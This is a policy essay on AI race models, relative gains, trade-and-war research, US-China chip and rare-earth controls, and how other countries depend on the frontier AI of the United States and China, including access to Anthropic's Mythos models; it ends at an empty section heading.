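*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams in which the first to build transformative AI determines the outcome for all. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

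Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A high μ, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, means more.

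If every team knows every capability, the strongest one wins, and it is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to full safety. At μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
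| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

This result weakens the case for having rivals inspect each other, but it depends on the assumption that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Teams cannot slow down because a rival has slowed down, or speed up because a rival has cheated, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take.

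Interdependence would enter this model mainly through e, because a country that trades with the winner, or owns shares in its companies, benefits from the winner's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share extraordinary profits, and writes a team's expected payoff as expected safety times [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. For two ignorant teams at μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises that payoff from 0.25 to 0.75. At most half of the increase comes from the better payoff for losing, and the rest comes from the teams taking more care.

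One-sided dependence could instead increase enmity, because a country that gets its chips, models and cloud services from a rival has particular reason to fear that rival's victory. The model cannot represent this effect because it gives every team the same level of enmity (e).

Trade in chips also changes the lead Δ, because it helps the laggard catch up. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity e is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5. Export controls that widen the lead to 0.5 would allow more caution if enmity stayed the same, but if they also raise enmity to 1, safety stays at 0.5. Much of the argument over chip controls and safety depends on which effect is larger, which the model does not determine.

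### When the danger itself deters

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that watch and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g below 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

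The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster that the firms would face in an all-out race. Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain pacing, which means keeping level with safety research. Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the state of play is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, the firms may end up either pacing or racing, in a situation that looks much like a stag hunt. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival races on earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too.

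They then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. A firm could use the delay to build a lead that its rival would never make up. The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let one unit of time be what a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Their formula then gives:

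| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.6 |
| 1.0 | any |

More information helps here, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' result, because a firm that knows its rival is watching gains less by speeding up. When the hazard is highest, it doesn't matter whether anyone is watching, because a firm that cheated would mostly endanger itself.

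Fear of disaster has an advantage over fear of losing trade. The trade loss L stays the same as the prize grows, but a disaster would destroy the prize as well, so a firm with more to win also has more to lose. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, though both governments would have to believe in the danger. The results also depend on firms being able to escape the danger by waiting for safety research to catch up. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A severe but constant risk cannot end the race there, because stopping doesn't remove it. Only a risk that grows with each further step can, and firms that already live with grave danger have little left to protect.

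### The fear that the other side will gain more

So far we have assumed that each side cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected to this assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Defenders of international institutions had considered cheating the main obstacle to cooperation. Grieco replied that states also fear a deal that everyone keeps if a partner gains more from it than they do, because the partner may later use that advantage against them.

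Let V be a state's gain, W its rival's gain, and k the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The state's utility is then V − k(W − V). Suppose an agreement would give one side 3 and the other 5, while no agreement would give each side 1. The first side values the agreement at 3 − 2k, so it prefers no agreement if k is greater than 1. Inspections will not change its mind, since it isn't worried about cheating.

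Duncan Snidal replied that this fear matters much less when there are more than two states. If two states that care only about relative position gain 3 each from a deal, neither has moved ahead, so the deal is worthless to them. If there are ten such states and two of them make the deal, each of the two gains 3, while the nine states it compares itself with gain an average of 0.33. States that stay out of deals are then likely to fall behind. Robert Powell argued instead that states care about relative gains when a rival could use them to attack successfully. If a war would do the attacker more harm than good, a rival's larger gain is much less of a threat.

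Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Grieco thought better of Powell's model but said it ignored other reasons why states care about relative gains.

Snidal's reply gives little reassurance about frontier AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. It applies better to middle powers, which can fall behind one another by refusing to cooperate with either leader. Powell's reply is harder to apply because nobody knows how much military advantage a given lead in AI would bring. That advantage also determines the size of T, so a government that believes a lead would be decisive has two reasons to refuse an agreement. Evidence against that belief would weaken both reasons.

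### What the record of trade and war shows

To test the old claim that trade keeps the peace, political scientists have mostly counted militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) used data for 1885 to 1992 and found that economic interdependence made disputes markedly less likely, as did democracy and membership of international organisations.

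Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The study covered 1870 to 1938, with 14,341 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year, including 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate dependence made disputes less likely, especially when it was mutual, but extensive ties made them more likely, whether or not the dependence was balanced. Barbieri found no effect on wars, although an effect would be hard to detect with only 14 of them.

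Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Barbieri's later work used a different specification and different measures, and other critics pointed out that a pair of states' conflict record in one year is not independent of earlier years. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, addressed both challenges with data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduces conflict.

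Erik Gartzke argued in 2007, from postwar data, that free capital markets, economic development and compatible interests explain peace better than shared democracy does. In Gartzke's account, financial ties help governments communicate. When investors are free to leave, a leader can show resolve without moving troops by making a threat that drives some investment away. Restrictions on chip exports might also show resolve, since they cost the government's own companies money.

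Friendly countries trade more, so all these studies must account for the possibility that peace causes trade. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, addressed this using data for 1962 to 2014. Cheaper air freight increased trade most between countries with a long sea route and a short air route. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Politics did not determine which pairs benefited. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the study's authors co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, a doubling of trade between two countries cut their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 percent. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave the same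 result.

That is the best evidence in the debate that trade itself helps prevent conflict. The 30 percent is a relative reduction, so a pair of countries with a 2 percent chance of conflict in a given year would go down to 1.4 percent. It is also an average over very different pairs. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) found a link between trade and peace among pairs of democracies, but a weak or absent one when one of the two countries was authoritarian. Trade may therefore do little to prevent conflict between the United States and China. Yet according to CSIS, China is among the countries whose risk of conflict trade reduced most. Both findings may be right, since the CSIS figure covers China and all its partners, not just the United States.

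### Expected trade

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) tries to explain why trade sometimes calms rivals and sometimes alarms them. Copeland argues that leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to stay on good terms, while those who expect to lose it may fight before their states grow weaker. Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, notes that the argument also depends on whether a state thinks interdependence will benefit it or make it vulnerable.

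Copeland's measure of dependence includes both the gains from trade and the cost of adjusting to its loss. If trade raises an economy from 100 to 107, but losing that trade would reduce it to 95, the state has 12 at stake. This offers an answer to Grieco, because the state that gains more from trade usually also becomes more vulnerable, and its partner may accept a smaller gain in return for leverage. Copeland explains American trade with China between 1985 and 2010 this way.

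Japan is the main example of failure. By Copeland's account, the Japanese government tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 to get the United States to relax its sanctions, which included an oil embargo. It moved definitively toward war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply. The book covers 40 cases from 1790 to 1991 and finds support for its theory in 86.7 percent of them. Benjamin Fordham, the harshest reviewer, objected that all 40 were crises or wars, or periods that ended in one. The book therefore leaves out cases in which trade might have prevented a conflict, such as the long peace between Britain and the United States after their Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96. It also never defines a great power,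 and counts China as one in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. Copeland replied that nobody can survey dead leaders about their expectations, so historians have to look for evidence of them in documents. That is a fair defence of the case studies, but it does not answer the objection that the 86.7 percent figure comes from a skewed selection of cases.

Even so, the repeated game should include expectations about future trade. If a government thinks trade will end with probability x whatever it does, cheating puts only (1 − x)L at risk. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and L = 4, the threshold for d is 0.25 when trade is secure, but 0.40 when the government thinks trade is 75 percent likely to end anyway. A supplier that announces new restrictions every few months therefore weakens its customer's reasons to comply, even before the restrictions take effect.

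### From trade and war to AI

The statistical studies measure threats and uses of force, so a government that secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit would not appear in their data. The evidence therefore bears more directly on whether rivalry over AI turns into war, for instance over Taiwan, than on whether the rivals keep an agreement about training.

The studies also mostly measure total trade, most of which has little to do with the dispute. Chips are different because they add to the buyer's AI capability. Selling more of them gives the buyer more to lose but also brings it closer to the frontier, where it has more to gain by cheating. Trade in soybeans or aircraft raises L without this drawback, as long as governments are willing to risk such trade over a dispute about AI.

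Copeland's theory has weaker evidence behind it, but it is easier to apply to AI than the statistics are, because it concerns expectations of future trade, which chip controls affect. If Beijing expects to do without American chips anyway, as its small orders of Nvidia's H200 suggest, the threat of losing them will do little to make it keep an agreement.

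## How the United States and China use chips and minerals against each other

China refines most of the world's strategic minerals, while American companies and their partners in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate nearly every later step in making an AI chip. Each government can therefore cut off something the other needs. Both have done so since 2022, and both have backed down at least once.

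### From refined minerals to data centres

The table follows the chain in order. The rare earths figure comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the chipmaking equipment figure from Camba's *The Burn and the Choke* (2026), and the others from Akimitsu's July 2026 count.

| Link | Leading supplier and share | Restriction in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
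| Refined rare earths | China, more than 90% | China requires export licences for seven elements |
| Gallium | China, 99% | China has suspended its ban on sales to the United States |
| Chipmaking machines | American and allied firms, about 90%; ASML, all extreme-ultraviolet machines | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan limit sales to China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips | The United States licenses the H200 and bars better chips |
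| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, 90% of advanced packaging | The United States makes chip factories check whom they work for |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | The United States restricts sales to China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% of cloud infrastructure | The United States requires licences for chips that serve large Chinese customers |

Nvidia's exact share depends on whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use, but the company is clearly large. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026) gives revenue of $115.8 billion for one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres.

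Few of the rare earths that China restricts go into AI chips. Dysprosium and terbium, for example, go into magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, so a cut-off would probably hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it hurt an AI laboratory. China can still use the harm to those industries to win concessions on chips.

The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to restrict chips made abroad, because almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment or design software.

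### Pressure and retreat, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated those controls a year later. The original limits covered only chips above a certain performance level, so Chinese companies had stocked up on slightly weaker Nvidia models. The update changed the thresholds and required licences for 43 more countries, after chip trade rose unusually sharply in some of them. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies had kept buying in huge volumes.

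American officials promised a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that the yard tends to grow. Each update to the controls closed a gap that buyers had found in the previous one, and politicians gain more by calling controls too weak than by defending limits on them.

Nvidia's H20 was another chip built to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted it too, along with chip-design software. The same month, China began requiring case-by-case licences for exports of seven rare earths. By August Trump had allowed exports of the H20 and the software again, reportedly in exchange for an easing of China's mineral controls. Washington had justified the chip controls as a security measure, but it won a concession only by relaxing them. Lind and Mastanduno object, with some reason, that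 trading away the controls defeats their purpose, which is to limit a rival's military capabilities.

A second round began within weeks, when the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates at the end of September 2025. Ten days later China answered with its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They covered five more elements and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This last rule copied the American practice of regulating foreign products. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the controls also covered lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds.

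After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. China also suspended for a year its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it kept its licensing rules for the first seven rare earths.

Neither side has made the truce permanent. In November 2026 China extended its pause to 10 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set the same date for the American pause. The matching dates suggest that each government makes its own restraint conditional on the other's. The gallium ban stays suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).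 Such short extensions give companies on both sides a good reason to look for other suppliers.

### The H200 and the missing orders

After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip about two generations behind Nvidia's newest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Under the rule, Nvidia's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that product to American customers, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders. Chinese buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A 25 percent tariff applies because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

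Nvidia shipped the first H200 chips to China in August 2026, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

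Beijing's import restrictions, rather than a lack of interest among Chinese companies, probably explain the "paucity of orders" that Bessent described. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each while facing growing demand for compute. The Chinese government seems to have accepted a shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

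The United States offered the chips and China's government refused most of them, the reverse of the usual chokepoint, in which the supplier withholds goods. Camba had predicted in January that selling such chips would keep China dependent on American hardware and discourage it from building its own. Washington made the same argument as part of its case for allowing the sales, but the prediction has not held up well so far.

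### The rule on remote use

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover selling computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* notes that companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips for their foreign offices. But a Malaysian data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to those companies.

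The rule of 16 November 2026 closes most of that gap. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and other countries under American arms embargoes must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also check their customers, including for any indirect ownership from those countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

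A data centre needs a licence to provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, which is far too few to train a frontier model but plenty for a smaller business. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

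Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access limit. If a country tolerates evasion, Commerce may restrict its imports or impose further licence requirements.

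The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which was unusual for a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. This meant that the Treasury, which takes part in the trade talks with China, helped write controls that those talks might soften.

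The rule gives the United States some of the panopticon effect that chip sales alone don't provide, because data centre operators know who rents their machines and now have to find out who owns those customers. Washington can put pressure on a foreign operator mainly because the operator needs future chips, so it has less influence over one that has all the chips it wants or can buy Chinese ones.

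At the same time, the United States formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced. The rule would have restricted exports of chips and of some models' trained parameters. American controls now concentrate on the compute needed to train and run frontier models.

### Why the United States needs allies

If the United States alone had stopped its companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could have taken many of the orders. American firms would have lost sales without depriving China of much. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to change their policies. That makes the arrangement cooperation in Keohane's sense, even though it is meant to harm an outsider and not everyone joined willingly. A former Biden official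 told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress".

Suppliers in this position face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain most by selling while the others held back.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) dealt with the same problem during the Cold War. Its members, including the United States, Japan and most NATO countries, met in Paris from 1949 to 1994 to agree which technologies to deny the Soviet bloc. COCOM never had a treaty, because several governments wanted to play down their part in it.

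CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members kept to a narrow list of military goods. In the 1970s they asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and each U.S. request encouraged other members to make their own. The Japanese company Toshiba turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. Toshiba and a Norwegian firm then sold the machines to the Soviet Union, whose navy used them to make quieter submarine propellers.

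COCOM's effects are hard to measure. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was a greater obstacle than the embargo, because Soviet factories could not absorb or spread the technology they obtained. Chinese companies are good at both, which matters when comparing the two countries.

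The alliance was most strained when Washington tried to control other countries' companies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied sanctions to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Coordinating export controls among allies is harder today than it was under COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export control body. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, for instance by withholding minerals. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about being drawn into a war between China and the United States.

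The current arrangement has no equivalent of the meetings in Paris. American officials negotiate with one government at a time and often announce controls before their partners do. Chinese companies used these delays to stockpile deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are less advanced than the extreme-ultraviolet ones they cannot buy. South Korea has no comparable export-control law, and Japan resisted when Washington wanted to add chemicals to the controls. To maintain its partners' support, the Biden administration let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China with some restricted technology.

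Washington can threaten holdouts because it claims authority over foreign-made machines that contain American parts, in some cases a single chip. But foreign companies can respond by redesigning their machines without American parts. After Washington applied similar rules to satellites, American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

Unpredictable policy adds to the strain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US policy reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. A Dutch minister who has angered Beijing to support a common policy will probably resent it if Washington trades away its own controls for minerals.

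Some American analysts want to revive COCOM in a new form. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force countries to choose sides, and some would stay out. Their history of COCOM suggests a compromise, since the group kept common lists and made joint decisions without a treaty. Regular, quiet meetings among the few governments that matter for chipmaking machines would at least shorten the delays.

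### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls made compute scarcer in China. Lind and Mastanduno cite an expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of the weaker H800 chips to train a model that an American company would train with 1,000 H100s. Camba reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs, and that the United States had about five times China's computing power for training, according to public data on supercomputers.

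Smuggling made up only a small part of the difference. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security, which Camba cites, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, or 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Legal rental of computing capacity abroad added to this.

But Chinese models did not fall behind in proportion to their developers' disadvantage in chips. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled leading American models although DeepSeek had trained it with far fewer and weaker chips. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, and concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. As of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best public American ones.

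R1 is weaker evidence against the export controls than it first seems. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips that the 2022 rule still allowed, so its success is not much evidence about the tighter controls that came later. American laboratories can also adopt more efficient methods and use them with more chips. A gap of some months between Chinese and American models could mean that the controls hardly mattered, or that they kept Chinese companies from catching up. Scarce compute may also limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than it limits the quality of China's best model, and comparing models would not measure that effect.

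### Whether they sped up Chinese chipmaking

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could not buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it used older machines to make 7-nanometre and then 5-nanometre chips. Smaller numbers mean finer manufacturing, and TSMC was already at 3 nanometres. A far larger share of TSMC's chips was also usable. In 2023 Huawei, the telecoms company that Washington had tried to cut off from advanced chips, released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. Huawei has since built a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many hired from foreign manufacturers. A state fund of roughly $50 billion supports the same effort. Lind and Mastanduno see this as a sign that the controls may be strengthening China's industry in the long run.

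The controls only partly explain the progress of China's chipmakers, because China was subsidising them well before 2022. But the controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from those chipmakers, which subsidies alone had done little to provide. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also protects domestic producers, just as an American embargo would, but by Beijing's own choice.

China's progress in making its own advanced chips is uncertain. SMIC's best chips depended on machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines wear out and need servicing, and the United States has pressed ASML to stop maintaining them. Bessent estimates that China is "many years behind", and Camba thinks it lacks viable substitutes. Neither claim has been properly tested, because Chinese companies have so far been able to combine domestic chips with stockpiled, rented and smuggled ones. If the new rule on remote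 use works, they will have to rely more on domestic chips.

US export controls on chips have probably both limited the compute China had in the years just after 2022 and made it more likely that China won't need American chips later. Whether a government thinks that was worthwhile depends mostly on when it expects the decisive years in AI to come.

### How long China's mineral leverage will last

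Camba argues that using mineral leverage depletes it, while chip leverage renews itself. When China restricted rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers and invested in new capacity. Refining technology is decades old and widely available, and new plants are under way in Canada, Australia, Norway and the United States. China's restrictions also hurt its own manufacturers, which buy the same metals. The benchmark price of one magnet material in China rose about 40 percent in August 2025 after a shipment disruption.

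Even so, the new projects would reduce China's advantage only by the early 2030s, and only if they start on time. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take the longest to replace, because they are hard to separate and their markets are small. China still licenses seven elements, including these two. American defence stockpiles would last some manufacturers several months, and the carmaker Hyundai holds about a year's supply, so neither would last until the new projects produce enough.

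Camba also applies the logic of substitution unevenly. High prices and fear of coercion lead Western countries to build refineries, but they also lead China to build chip factories. Camba replies that chip technology keeps advancing in a way that refining does not. This difference supports the view that America's leverage will last longer, but it doesn't make China's leverage weak in the meantime. Camba concedes that China's October 2025 controls won the suspension of the affiliates rule, which took about a month.

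### What the exchange did to talks on AI safety

Mutual dependence has made both governments more restrained, mainly in their use of trade controls. Each suspended its controls because the other's were hurting it. Neither is known to have offered chips or minerals in exchange for limits on AI development, and the pressure has not led either country to slow its work on frontier models.

The pressure also did not stop the two countries from talking. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions only days after the remote-access rule. AsiaOne reports that Bessent believed competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That is plausible, since the pledge leaves each side free to build models as capable as it likes.

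China would, however, be wary of any limit on training that fixed in place the lead that American controls exist to preserve. It would probably want access to chips as part of such a deal. American critics would then object, as Lind and Mastanduno did about the H20, that Washington was trading away its security. The controls have thus given the United States an obvious concession to offer but made it politically difficult to offer. Beijing's refusal of the H200 has since made that concession less valuable, at least for chips of that generation.

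## How countries without frontier models depend on those that have them

The United States and China can each retaliate when the other withholds something, but most other countries can't, because they have little that either needs as badly. Ninety percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in those two countries, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

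Of the two leading countries, the United States has far more AI compute than China. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government may therefore have authority over a data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai if an American company owns it.

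These estimates leave 10 to 18 percent of compute for everyone else. A country that wanted Chinese chips instead of American ones would also find few for sale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese companies are already short of chips.

### What a cut-off would do at each layer

| Layer | First effect of a cut-off | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
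| Chips | Expansion stops, while installed chips keep running | Older chips, a few Chinese ones |
| Cloud services | Programs and files on the supplier's servers go out of reach | Domestic servers, if they are ready |
| Hosted models | Every task that uses the model stops | A rival's model or an open-weight one |
| Updates | Nothing at first, then the model falls behind | Local engineers who can retrain it |
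| Skilled staff | New projects slow down | Training people at home, which takes years |

A cut-off that takes effect quickly can do less harm than a slower one. A country that loses access to a hosted model may have a substitute running within days, but one that loses its supply of chips will see little effect for a year and then have no quick remedy.

Dependence on foreign updates is the kind that governments most easily overlook. Singh and Sengupta point out that a country that trains a model at home can still become dependent later, as it adds foreign services and updates. They think India is at risk because it is paying for computers and models without a coordinated plan for maintaining the models.

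Staff are the one part of AI development where the United States is losing ground. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). This should help other countries keep their experts, although they also tend to go where the large computers are.

### Who had access to Mythos

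In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public because attackers could use the same skill. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

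The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the White House objected to a longer access list that spring on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve it. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries. That list may be incomplete, but it includes no country from Africa, Latin America or the Gulf. Most known recipients were companies, such as Samsung, so a country could be on the list without its government having access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were two exceptions.

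On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, was already on general sale. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

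The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence against its claim.

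Some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version, while ENISA was shut out (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). According to Techzine, ENISA had been invited to join Project Glasswing before Anthropic told it that access was no longer possible.

The G7 leaders met in France that week and discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that "the other six are quite annoyed and upset".

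On 26 June the US government allowed a group of companies and institutions, all American, to use Mythos 5. The group had more than 100 members, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide a few days later, after an 18-day absence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Mythos 5 until September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026). OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models by then, which suggests that having two American suppliers has some value even when one government regulates both.

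### Why attackers may be better supplied than defenders

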